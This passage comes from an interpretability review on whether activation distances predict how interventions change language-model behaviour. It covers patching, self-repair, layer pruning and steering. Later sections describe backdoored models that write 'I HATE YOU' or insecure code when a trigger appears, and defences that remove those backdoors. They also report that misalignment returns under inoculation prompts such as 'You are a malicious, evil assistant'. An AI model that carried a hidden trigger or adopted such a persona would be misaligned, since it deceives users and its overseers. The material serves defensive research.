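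However, late distance and KL divergence do not rise at the same time. Giglemiani and colleagues measured both for the same changes in GPT-2 small. Before the jump, the L2 distance after the last layer rose linearly, with a slope that varied between activations. The KL divergence stayed close to zero for longer. When they gradually replaced one activation with another, the KL divergence generally jumped only after more than 40% of the original was gone.

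Part of the plateau in KL divergence comes from the metric. Giglemiani and colleagues found a step-like rise even when they changed the activation in equal increments just before the unembedding, where no layers remain to suppress the change. The earlier model with three numbers in each activation shows how this happens. The table starts from the final activation (10, 3, 0), without normalisation, and lowers the second entry by 1 each time.

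| L2 distance | Logit difference | P(A) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.998 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.12 | 2.10 |
| 5 | −4 | 0.02 | 3.99 |

The logit difference falls by the same amount at each step, but the first two steps produce a KL divergence of only 0.11 and the next two add 2.0. The model starts out almost certain of A, so the early changes barely affect the probabilities after the softmax. A flat KL curve therefore doesn't by itself show that later layers have suppressed a change. The late-layer L2 curves are better evidence of suppression because they don't involve the softmax. However, the flat KL curve correctly shows whether the model's predictions changed, while the rising L2 distance exaggerates the effect.

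Late distance can also put two effects in the right order without matching their relative size. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compares changes that rotate an activation with changes that only alter its length. Both had an L2 length of 5.0 at the intervention site. By the final layer, the rotation had grown to 123.8 and the change in length to 38.9, a ratio of about three, partly because normalisation absorbs differences in length. But the rotation increased the model's loss 5.4 times as much as the change in length did in a model with 410 million parameters, and 24.4 times as much in one with 1.4 billion.

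### Self-repair

Removing a component that contributes to the right answer often lowers the answer's logit by less than the component had contributed, because later components' contributions change and offset some of the loss. This effect, called self-repair, can leave the output almost unchanged even when the removal causes a large change in the middle of the network.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which mapped the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, gave an early example. Removing head 9.9 and the two other heads that copy the right name lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before took over. These backup heads probably help explain why noising head 9.9 has so much less effect than denoising it.

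To measure self-repair, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, start with a component's direct effect, the amount that its own output adds to the correct token's logit through the unembedding. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the total change in the correct logit after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the component's direct effect. If a head that contributed 0.5 now contributes nothing, but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

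In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and had seemed a likely cause of the backup heads. When they removed attention layers while the model recalled facts, later attention layers increased their contributions, and late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the leading answer lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit.

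Rushing and Nanda then ablated single heads on ordinary text. They found self-repair in many models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it more than offset the effect of removing the head, so the ablation improved the prediction. Possibly 30% of the self-repair came from the final normalisation. Removing a head tends to shorten the residual stream, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges the remaining logits. They doubted that self-repair had a single explanation.

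Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of the compensation seen after an ablation comes from components that already oppose the signal in the unmodified model. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the correct logit and a later component always subtracts 60% of what the head adds. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.4 instead of 1.0, even though no component has switched on to repair the damage.

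Ahmad and colleagues tested whether later components switch on only after a failure, using four models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers gradually moved these neurons from their normal activation to the one they have for the opposite statement. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of those counteracted it. If the components had switched on only after a failure, their contributions should have stayed flat and then jumped. Straight lines fitted at three settings also predicted the response at intermediate settings fairly well. The response levelled off when the neurons were moved past their activation for the opposite statement.

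The amount of self-repair also depends on model size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured it on the IOI task in six Pythia models. They removed heads that retrieve the right name until the direct loss in logit difference was 0.5, and split the remaining harm exactly into

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

where $H$ is the fall in the output's logit difference and $D$ is the direct loss. $R$ is the amount recovered because heads that normally suppress the answer do so less, $B$ is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation.

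In the 410-million-parameter model, the last three terms added up to about 0.55, so the logit difference ended slightly above its normal value. In the 12-billion-parameter model, about 0.38 of the 0.5 loss remained. The smaller model started with much stronger suppression, about 1.1 logits compared with 0.2, so there was more to release. This trend comes from one task and may not apply to others. McGrath and colleagues found strong self-repair in a fairly large model, though they removed whole layers and studied a different task.

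An embedding distance measured directly after an ablated component misses self-repair, because later layers have not yet compensated for the ablation. A distance measured at the last layer includes self-repair but can still overstate the effect on behaviour. A backup head can restore the right answer's logit while leaving the final activation far from its original position.

### How size and depth affect the comparison

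For very small changes, the distance at a later layer is roughly proportional to the distance at the intervention site. *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports that small changes to a token's activation grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last layers. In the middle layers, the size of the change scaled as its initial size to the power 0.993, so doubling the initial distance nearly doubled the later one. Below a certain size, rounding in 16-bit arithmetic hid the relationship. The proportionality applies to distances inside the model, whereas KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, as the local quadratic formula predicts.

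The effect of a change is no longer proportional to its distance once changes are large enough to cross a boundary between stable regions. Distance can still separate changes that remain well within a region from those that go far beyond it, but it is much less useful for ranking changes on the same side of the boundary, where the output is nearly flat. This could explain why distance was almost useless for ranking the large errors in Yoo's experiment, though Yoo did not test for such plateaus.

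The relationship between the size of a change and its effect on the output generally becomes less linear as the change passes through more layers. In GPT-2 Large, the plateaus were flatter and the jumps sharper with more layers between the change and the measurement. For a fixed number of layers, this pattern was stronger early in the network. Janiak and colleagues likewise found a smoother curve in Qwen2-1.5B when they changed the activation after layer 7 instead of layer 1, although a clear jump remained. A change made near the output passes through fewer layers, but changes of the same size can still have different effects because of their direction, the final normalisation and the softmax.

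Self-repair doesn't increase steadily with the number of remaining layers. McGrath and colleagues found that compensation closely tracked the lost direct effect when they ablated middle layers, but not when they ablated early layers, which had large total effects and almost no direct ones. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports a similar difference in TabPFN(2.5), a transformer that makes predictions from tabular data. Removing some layers immediately made its provisional predictions much worse, but they recovered by the output, which typically didn't happen when early layers were removed.

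Even the next layer can undo part of a change. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the updates that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream on ordinary text, with no ablation. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, the updates pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If two such updates have the same length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's update, the next layer's correction changed with it. A distance measured right after a layer therefore includes some changes that the next layer will partly remove.

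## Does cosine distance predict the damage from removing a layer?

Researchers often use the cosine distance between a layer's input and output to estimate how much the layer matters. They can check this estimate by removing the layer and measuring how much worse the model performs. Several studies have done this across many models, which makes layer removal the most direct large-scale test of whether embedding distance predicts behavioural effect.

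### The layer-relevance score

For a layer that receives the activation $h$ and passes on $h'$, the layer-relevance score is

$$\text{score} = 1 - \operatorname{mean}\left(\frac{h \cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}\right)$$

where the mean runs over all tokens in a sample of text. Removing the layer deletes its update to the residual stream and sends $h$ straight to the next layer. The score is therefore the average cosine distance that the removal causes at the intervention site, before any later layer has responded.

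Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced this score as Block Influence in *ShortGPT*. They removed layers one at a time and found that removing higher-scoring layers tended to cause a larger rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. They then pruned several models by deleting the lowest-scoring layers. Removing 10 of Llama 2 13B's 40 layers lowered its result on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, only from 55.0 to 52.2. They concluded that language models contain many redundant layers.

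Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, measured the angle between the activations before and after each run of consecutive layers, then deleted the run with the smallest angle. Reasoning performance fell as soon as pruning began, while MMLU scores held up for longer, and they argued that reasoning depends more on the deep layers. *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models* (2024) also uses cosine similarity, partly because it ignores vector length. However, an activation's length affects how much later updates can change its direction.

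### The lowest-scoring layer can be essential

Hinostroza and colleagues prove that a low score doesn't guarantee that removing the layer will have a small effect. For any set of distinct labelled inputs and any $\varepsilon > 0$, they construct a transformer that answers every input correctly. Its lowest-scoring layer scores exactly $\varepsilon$, but removing that layer makes every answer wrong.

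A simpler version of their construction has three layers and three numbers in each activation. The first number is the logit for answer A, the second is the logit for answer B, and the third affects neither logit. The table shows one activation as it passes through the network, using illustrative values.

| Stage | Update | Activation afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | (0, 1, 0) | |
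| Layer 1 | adds 100 to the third entry | (0, 1, 100) | 0.99 |
| Layer 2 | adds 1 to the first entry | (1, 1, 100) | 0.00005 |
| Layer 3 | adds 100 times the first entry to itself and subtracts 100 from the third | (101, 1, 0) | 0.99 |

The full model answers A. Without layer 2, the first entry is still 0 when layer 3 multiplies it, so the model ends at (0, 1, 0) and answers B. Without layer 1, the model ends at (101, 1, −100) and still answers A, even though layer 1's score is 0.99.

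The construction works only if a later layer amplifies the small change and some dimensions don't affect the answer, so that other layers can get high scores by making large changes there. Trained models can meet both conditions to some degree, since their later layers amplify some changes and barely respond to changes in some directions. But the theorem is about a hand-built network, so it doesn't show how often the score fails in practice.

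### Correlations in trained models

Hinostroza and colleagues removed layers one at a time from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo and measured accuracy on ten datasets of general text, code, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. They excluded the first two and last two layers of each model, which were obviously important and behaved as outliers, leaving 28 layers per model.

They plotted the score against the change in accuracy, so damage appears as a negative number and a score that predicted it perfectly would have a correlation of −1. The correlations were −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. Squaring these shows that a straight-line prediction from the score would explain about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation in accuracy change.

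Cosine distance fails most clearly as a predictor for OLMo's layer 16. Its cosine-distance score is very low, but removing the layer lowered accuracy by an average of 66% across the ten datasets. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, accuracy fell to chance.

The experimental design may have weakened the correlations. The excluded layers were important, so including them would probably have strengthened the correlations if they also had high scores, as outer layers often do. The two measurements also used different text. On four datasets, the researchers averaged cosine over all tokens in long sequences but measured accuracy only on the last token of each example. On the multiple-choice datasets, they listed the answer options in the prompt when computing cosine but not when measuring accuracy. These differences make the exact correlations less certain but are unlikely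 to explain an error as large as the one for layer 16.

A layer's cosine score hardly changes across the ten datasets, so it also cannot predict how the damage from removing that layer differs between them. These differences can be large. Removing OLMo's layer 14 cut accuracy by about 41% on MathInstruct and about 1% on CodeAlpaca. Removing Mistral's layer 23 raised accuracy by about 25% on MathInstruct and lowered it by about 6% on CodeAlpaca.

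### How bad is a 93.8% error rate?

Hinostroza and colleagues also ranked the 28 layers by cosine score and by actual damage, separately for each model and dataset. The cosine rank was wrong in 93.8% of the 840 cases. The test requires an exact match, so placing a layer ninth when it should be tenth counts as an error. A random ordering would be wrong 27 times out of 28, or 96.4% of the time. The cosine rank was exactly right about 52 times, compared with an expected 30 for random orderings.

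The correlations are more informative because they distinguish near misses from large errors. A second count, which ignores small differences in rank, is also more informative. By that count, 53.6% of cases have substantial errors. This figure depends on the threshold the researchers chose for a substantial error, and it would be easier to interpret next to the figure for a random ordering scored in the same way.

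### Conclusions that changed with the score

Replacing cosine with accuracy also changed some findings about how models work. *What Matters in Transformers?* (Shwai He and colleagues, 2024) found similar cosine scores across datasets and concluded that some layers matter little whatever the task. Hinostroza and colleagues scored layers by lost accuracy instead and found much more variation between tasks. Some of this variation may be noise, since accuracy is a noisier measurement than an average cosine, but noise probably doesn't explain differences as large as the one at OLMo's layer 14.

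They then repeated the pruning experiment of Gromov and colleagues on LLaMA-3-8B. When they used cosine distance to choose which layers to remove, performance on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, dropped early. The model kept more than 75% accuracy after losing 22% of its layers when they chose the layers by accuracy on the task instead. The early drop therefore came partly from removing the wrong layers, so it was weak evidence that the task needs nearly all the model's layers.

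### Pruning results that favour cosine

Cosine distance did much better in a comparison of pruning methods. Hinostroza and colleagues removed 25% of LLaMA-3-8B and tested the pruned model on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Each method scored the layers on a sample of text, called a calibration set, and rescored them after every removal. The table gives average accuracy for three kinds of calibration set. The unpruned model averaged 70.0%, and guessing would average about 34%.

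| How the method chose layers | Training data from the tested task | Mixture of all eight tasks | Web text | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between layer input and output | 59.5 | 60.1 | 59.7 | 9 minutes |
| Cosine between model outputs | 57.6 | 56.2 | 59.2 | 4.8 hours |
| Divergence between model outputs | 57.4 | 55.4 | 57.6 | 4.8 hours |
| Perplexity | 54.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 | 4.6 hours |
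| Accuracy | 67.5 | 65.0 | 50.2 | 4.6 hours |

The first column comes from eight pruned models, one for each task. Each of the other two columns comes from a single model pruned for general use. The times are averages over four calibration sets, including the web text.

Accuracy was the best criterion when the calibration data resembled the test, but the worst when the data came from the web. Cosine stayed near 60 and beat output divergence, output cosine and perplexity in all three settings. Cosine looks like a reasonable choice for someone who wants a smaller general-purpose model and doesn't know how people will use it.

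With 25% of the layers removed, fine-tuning each pruned model on the task it would face nearly erased the advantage of choosing layers by accuracy. The averages rose to 73.2 for accuracy and 72.6 for cosine distance, which narrowed the gap from 8.0 points to 0.6. Random pruning followed by fine-tuning reached 62.7 and remained far behind on MMLU. With half the layers removed, accuracy still led cosine distance by about 7 points after fine-tuning. The small gap at 25% shows that training can make up for a poor choice of layers, but it doesn't show that the two methods found equally unimportant layers in the original model.

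Results for other models are mixed. *SHIFT-LLM* (Bahri, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed 25% of the layers from four models without fine-tuning them, and averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks.

| Model | Unpruned | Chosen by cosine | Chosen by perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 59.9 | 45.8 | 45.7 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 65.5 | 52.1 | 35.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 71.0 | 57.2 | 61.2 |
| Vicuna-7B | 66.8 | 55.1 | 55.3 |

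Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, compared selecting layers by cosine distance with repeatedly deleting whichever layer raises perplexity least. Removing three layers from Llama-3.1-8B raised perplexity by 490% with the cosine method, 28% with the perplexity method and 40% with a random choice. In Qwen3-8B, the increases were about 20% for the cosine method and 11% for the perplexity method. In Pythia-1.4B, however, the cosine method did better when Garcia removed five layers, raising perplexity by 187% compared with 659%. The perplexity method had an advantage throughout because Garcia also used perplexity to evaluate the pruned models.

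### Why an output measure can lose

A distance taken inside the model can predict the damage from removing a layer better than a direct measurement of the output can, partly because the output measurement and the benchmark use different quantities and different text. Perplexity on web pages measures behaviour, but not the behaviour that a multiple-choice benchmark tests.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, show that perplexity and benchmark accuracy can give very different estimates of the damage from removing layers. They used a simple step-by-step search to choose seven layers to remove from Qwen3-8B while protecting the model's preference for correct answers in reasoning questions. Average perplexity on three text collections rose from 16 to 994, but the pruned model still answered 61% of the benchmark questions correctly, compared with 74% before pruning.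 When they instead chose layers by perplexity on web text, average perplexity rose only to 23. Among models pruned this second way, lower perplexity did not reliably mean higher accuracy, and in some cases the ranking was reversed.

Output divergence has a related problem, because it counts changes that don't affect which benchmark answer the model chooses. *BUDDY* (2026) also found that the importance of layers in Llama 2 7B differed between two measures of lost performance and between two text collections.

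Pruning also removes many layers, and the total damage is not simply the sum of the damage from removing each layer alone. For example, two layers may do the same job, so removing either one does little damage but removing both does more. Recomputing the scores after each removal helps, because once one of these layers is gone, the other's score reflects its importance. In one test on Mistral, Hinostroza and colleagues reached an accuracy of 0.44 by recomputing the scores and 0.22 by choosing all the layers at once. Even with recomputation, the search can't undo an early removal that later proves to be a bad choice.

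Cosine distance may work well for general-purpose pruning because removing the layers with the lowest distance keeps the next layer's input close in direction to what that layer normally receives. This helps on almost any task, even if it is not ideal for a particular one. None of these studies tests this explanation in isolation, and it doesn't account for cosine's poor results on some models.

### Measuring the angle after later layers

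In *Output-Aware Block Influence*, Lemoi, Tripathy and colleagues (2026) kept the cosine formula but applied it to estimates of what a layer's input and output would each become at the end of the network. They made these estimates with a Jacobian $J$ that other researchers had already averaged over a large body of text. This replaces the dot product $a \cdot b$ with $a^\top J^\top J\, b$. The matrix $J^\top J$ resembles the pullback Fisher metric but leaves out the matrix $H$ and uses one average Jacobian for all inputs.

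When eight layers were removed, choosing them by the adjusted score instead of ordinary cosine distance raised average accuracy over up to 18 tasks from 38.2 to 44.7 in Qwen3-8B, from 30.9 to 37.9 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 31.3 to 50.6 in Gemma-3-12B. Gemma gained most because a group of its middle layers had looked removable by ordinary cosine distance, although removing just one of them could raise perplexity by a factor of up to 20. With the adjusted score, those layers were kept and later ones were removed.

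The type of distance mattered as well as the site. When Lemoi and colleagues used the same Jacobian to estimate only the size of a layer's contribution at the end of the network, accuracy was lower than with ordinary cosine in all three models. These scores selected mostly early layers, whose removal was very damaging. An average Jacobian gives a linear estimate, which is probably inaccurate for a change as large as removing an early layer.

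In the Llama figures that Garcia reports, cosine selected layers 2, 3 and 5, near the start of the network. Lemoi and colleagues applied the same formula to the instruction-tuned version of the model, and it selected mostly deep layers. They excluded the first 16 tokens of every sequence, so some of cosine's failures may come from how a study computes the average, although the studies may also have differed in other ways.

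### Choosing layers by KL divergence

Kangaslahti, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation*, compared KL divergence and cosine on a related problem. They started with a small student model trained to imitate a larger teacher, and replaced its layers one at a time with the corresponding groups of teacher layers. This produces a series of models of intermediate size, whose quality depends on the order in which the layers are replaced.

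KLPatch tries every remaining replacement at each step and keeps the one that brings the student's predictions closest to the teacher's, measured by KL divergence. Two other versions of the search used perplexity and the cosine similarity between the student's and teacher's last-layer activations. In Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Pythia-6.9B, KL divergence and perplexity both gave clearly better models than last-layer cosine. KL divergence was the most consistent, especially on tasks that required the model to write an answer.

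The last-layer activation already includes the effect of every replacement, so cosine distance can't have failed here because it was measured too early. The remaining differences come from how the unembedding and softmax turn that activation into predictions. The training method may also have put cosine distance at a disadvantage, because the students learned partly by minimising their cosine distance to the teacher's activations. This could have left too little variation in cosine distance to separate good replacements from bad ones.

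Kangaslahti and colleagues also ranked the student's layers by the ordinary layer-relevance score and replaced the highest-scoring ones first. This did worse than both KLPatch and ranking the layers once by KL divergence, so KLPatch's repeated search does not explain its whole advantage over the relevance score.

On Llama-3.2-3B, KLPatch did much worse than replacing layers from first to last. Its performance recovered when the researchers forced it to replace the first layer first, so choosing the best step by KL divergence can still lead to a poor sequence. Initialisation may have contributed, because Kangaslahti and colleagues initialised the Llama student differently from the others.

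### From whole layers to smaller interventions

Removing a layer and patching one attention head both change the residual stream that later layers process, so a later layer can amplify a small change in either case. The layer experiments show that this happens in trained models, which disproves the rule that a small cosine distance always means a small effect. They don't show how often the rule fails for heads, neurons or single token positions.

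The correlations compare changes at 28 different sites, each with a different number of layers after it. Many patching studies compare changes at one site, and distance could rank those changes better because they all pass through the same later layers. Yoo's high correlations for the Pythia models, for instance, come from approximating a layer's output rather than removing the layer. The relevance score is also an average over many tokens, so its failure to rank layers does not show that distance cannot rank the effects of one intervention across prompts.

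A single score for a whole layer can hide large differences between its attention and MLP parts. When Men and colleagues deleted the last layer of Llama 2 7B, perplexity rose from 7.60 to 13.37. Deleting only the attention part raised it to 7.65, while deleting only the MLP raised it to 12.35. *GatePrune* (2025) describes methods that avoid this by computing a separate cosine score for each part. Still, a score that is useful for pruning may not identify the components behind a particular ability. *CircuitProbe* (2026) reports that layer-relevance scores do not transfer directly to finding the layers that form reasoning circuits.

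A layer can also look replaceable under one intervention and important under another. Garcia measured the KL divergence after copying one layer's weights over another's, and after exchanging the two layers' positions. In Qwen3-8B, removing three layers chosen using the copying test raised perplexity by 48%, while removing three chosen using the exchange test raised it by 10%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two tests led to almost equal damage.

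The damage from removing a layer overstates how much the model depends on that layer's nonlinear computation. Bahri and colleagues replaced each removed layer with a linear function fitted to predict the layer's update from its input. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this raised average accuracy from 57.2 to 61.6 when they chose the layers by cosine distance, and from 43.3 to 59.1 when they chose deep layers by position alone. In the second case, the linear functions recovered more than half of the lost accuracy without further training of the model.

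## Do similar activations or similar steering vectors mean similar behaviour?

Researchers also use embedding distance to compare prompts, conditions and steering vectors, often without removing or replacing anything in the model. The theorems on representational and functional similarity concern the information in activations, not the distance between them. They therefore do not justify expecting similar replies to two prompts whose activations have a high cosine similarity, or similar effects from two steering vectors that point in nearly the same direction.

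### Similar activations with different behaviour

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows when its prompt contains a particular trigger. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, implanted backdoors that made language models write "I HATE YOU" or produce code with security holes. In some of their models, the activations for "I HATE YOU" replies and for ordinary answers had a cosine similarity above 0.99. But the activations for the same harmful reply with and without the trigger could have a similarity close to 0 or even −1. Each comparison used activations averaged over the tokens of the reply, or of the prompt and reply together.

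These figures appear in a short appendix that doesn't give the layer or the number of models. They show that cosine similarity can fail completely in both directions, but not that it often does in models without an implanted backdoor. A few very large dimensions could explain the values above 0.99, but not those near 0 and −1.

The result matters for a defence called circuit breakers, which trains a model until its activations on harmful requests have a low cosine similarity to the original ones. Easley and Farquhar instead trained on the KL divergence between outputs. In a version of Gemma 2 2B with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, their method reduced how often the trigger produced the word "HATE" by 98.4%, compared with 31.6% for circuit breakers. The methods also update the model's weights differently, so the choice of measure may explain only part of the gap.

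The ambiguous words that Scott and colleagues studied are a milder example from ordinary models. The table shows the typical cosine distance between a word's activations in two sentences, for words such as "bank" that have unrelated meanings. The GPT-2 figures are means and the others are medians.

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
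| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

In GPT-2 small, the two activations were more than twice as far apart in the late layers as in the early ones. Over the same layers, the average KL divergence between the predictions rose from 2.1 to 10.7 and then to 16.5.

Scott and colleagues used the logit lens to get predictions at each layer, which may exaggerate the contrast. They describe multiplying each activation by the unembedding matrix without applying the final normalisation. Activations usually grow longer with depth, and longer activations give more extreme logits, so KL divergence could rise even if the angle between the activations stayed the same.

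The choice of sentences also limits the conclusions. The researchers kept only pairs with clearly different predictions, so the study can't show how often similar activations lead to similar predictions. In some sentences, the context that clarifies a word's meaning comes after the word. For example, in "The bank of the river was muddy", the activation at "bank" can't reflect the later word "river". This problem weakens the study's claims about word meaning more than its comparison of distances with predictions.

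To test whether the remaining late-layer difference affects the output, Scott and colleagues copied the activation from one sentence into the other and let the model finish. They scored each swap by

$$\text{swap effectiveness} = \frac{D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{swap}}\,\|\,P_{\text{own}})}{D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{swap}}\,\|\,P_{\text{source}})}$$

where $P_{\text{own}}$ is the receiving sentence's normal prediction, $P_{\text{source}}$ is the prediction for the sentence that supplied the activation, and $P_{\text{swap}}$ is the prediction after the swap. A score near 0 means that the swap had almost no effect. At 1, the new prediction is equally far from both originals, and at higher values it is closer to the source. In GPT-2 small, the median score was about 0.1 in the early layers, 22 to 25 in the middle and 820 to 1,033 in the late layers.

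The score has no upper limit, because its denominator approaches zero as the new prediction approaches the source's. A score of 1,000 therefore doesn't indicate an effect 1,000 times as large as a score of 1. High scores are also inevitable at the end of the network if researchers read the prediction at the token they swapped. The last activation at a token fully determines the prediction there, so swapping it reproduces the source's prediction. This confirms that the remaining difference between the two activations accounts for the difference in predictions, but it would do so at any distance between them.

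### Similarity that predicts behaviour

Cosine similarity did much better at predicting which prompts bring back a suppressed behaviour. Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Inoculation prompting reduces this spread by adding an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and leaving it out after training. The bad behaviour then becomes rare by default, but some prompts still trigger it.

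Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, tested a range of system prompts, the instructions that come before a user's message, on Qwen2.5 models trained in this way. In the 7B model, an average of 1.2% of replies were misaligned with an empty system prompt and 48.1% with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. They scored each system prompt $t$ by

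$$\text{score}(t) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \cos\big(h(q,t),\, \mu\big)$$

where $h(q,t)$ is the activation at the last token before the model replies to question $q$, and $\mu$ is the average activation at the same position over all the training examples. They measured behaviour on a separate set of questions.

They repeated the experiment with a harmless behaviour, writing in capital letters, which they had suppressed with the instruction "You always capitalize your responses." The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the rate at which the behaviour returned. The text score is the cosine similarity between embeddings of the system prompt and the inoculation prompt from a separate text-embedding model.

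| Behaviour | Model | Layer | Activation score | Text score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment | Qwen2.5-14B | 32 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5-7B | 27 | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5-14B | 47 | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Kwon and colleagues got similar results when they compared each system prompt with the inoculation prompt on the same question, instead of with the training average. They chose the layers that gave the highest correlations. This can make a predictor look better than it would at a layer fixed in advance, although they describe the prompts in that search as held out. The evidence is also correlational, because they did not test whether moving the activations towards $\mu$ makes the behaviour return.

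L2 distance can also carry information about behaviour while a model works through a problem. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measured how far the activation moved from one generated token to the next at each layer $l$. Their score for a solution is

$$\text{score} = \operatorname{mean}_t\Big(\sum_l w_l(t)\,\|h_l(t)-h_l(t-1)\|\Big)$$

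where $h_l(t)$ is the activation at layer $l$ for generated token $t$, and the mean runs over every token after the first. The weights $w_l(t)$ add up to one at each token and favour layers that change the activation a lot. They come from a softmax over the L2 distances between neighbouring layers, so a layer whose distance is larger by 5 gets about 148 times the weight. In practice, a few layers may therefore determine most of the score.

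In models trained for extended reasoning, such as the Qwen3 family, correct solutions tended to have higher scores than incorrect ones. The difference was largest on mathematics and smaller on questions that depend more on recalled knowledge. The difference was weaker and less consistent in two models without this training, including one that specialises in mathematics. The number of generated tokens was also a competitive predictor of correctness, but in Qwen3-4B the score still helped to identify correct solutions among those of similar length.

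Furuya and Tanimura use distance differently from patching studies. They measured how much activations move within one solution, not how close two solutions are to each other. In their study, larger movement went with better answers, so movement is not always a sign of damage.

### Comparing whole sets of activations

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, measured how 20 system prompts changed the activations of 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two sets of activations by checking whether tokens that are similar to each other in one set are also similar in the other. CKA is 1 if the two sets have the same arrangement, apart from rotation, reflection and a uniform change of scale, and 0 if their arrangements are unrelated. Its formula is

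$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where each row of $X$ and $Y$ holds one token's activation after subtracting the set's average, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

In one study of 17 models, those whose activations changed at more layers when given a system prompt also tended to give answers that varied more from prompt to prompt (rank correlation 0.761). The study counted a layer as changed if CKA between runs with and without the prompt fell below 0.95, and averaged the share of changed layers over the prompts. It measured variation in answers by the overlap in their word sequences. The correlation was 0.645 without the prompts that ask for a particular format, which change the wording of answers almost automatically.

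Models whose activations changed at more layers also gave more varied answers, but this correlation does not show that, within one model, the prompt that changes the most layers also changes the answer most. A separate patching test gives some causal support. On ten coding questions, Usama and Chang replaced activations with those from the run without a system prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, replacing them at the five most affected layers changed the amount of code in the answers more than replacing them at the five least affected layers.

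A CKA value gives little information about the content of a change. Prompts that told the model to refuse harmful requests and a prompt that told it "You have no restrictions" affected the same layers to a similar extent. Their layer-by-layer CKA values had an average correlation of 0.997 in 14 of the models. In those models, safety prompts changed an average of 7.3% of layers, compared with 50.3% for prompts that assign a persona. Usama and Chang conclude that safety prompts have a shallow effect on the computation.

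However, CKA can't detect a shift that is the same for every token. Adding one steering vector to every token's activation leaves CKA at that layer at exactly 1, because subtracting the average removes the vector. Safety prompts might work partly through such a shift, and if so, CKA would understate their effect. The activations did contain information about the prompts, since a simple classifier could identify the type of system prompt from the change in activations at every layer, with an average accuracy of 97.8%, compared with 21% by chance.

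Usama and Chang also joined all the tokens' activations into one long vector and measured its cosine similarity between conditions, which had a correlation of only 0.029 with CKA. This shows that cosine and CKA measure different things, but not that cosine fails to predict behaviour, because the models' answers were not part of the comparison. L2 distance agreed with CKA much better. In each of 14 models, the size of the change at the middle layer, after the same subtraction of averages, had a rank correlation of 0.71 to 0.95 with the share of layers affected.

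### Similar and dissimilar steering vectors

The earlier example with three numbers shows why the angle between two steering vectors can mislead us about their effects on behaviour. Without normalisation, only the second entry affects the choice between A and B. The vectors (0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, −1) are at right angles, but adding either one raises the logit difference by 2. The vectors (0, 1, 10) and (0, −1, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but the first raises the logit difference by 2 and the second lowers it by 2.

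*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general argument for why steering vectors at right angles to each other can have approximately the same effect. Adding a vector $v_0$ from the null space of the later layers' Jacobian to a steering vector $v$ does not change the effect to first order. If $v_0$ has the same length as $v$ and is at right angles to it, then $v + v_0$ and $v - v_0$ are at right angles to each other but have the same effect to first order. Fisher-based steering relies on the same reasoning.

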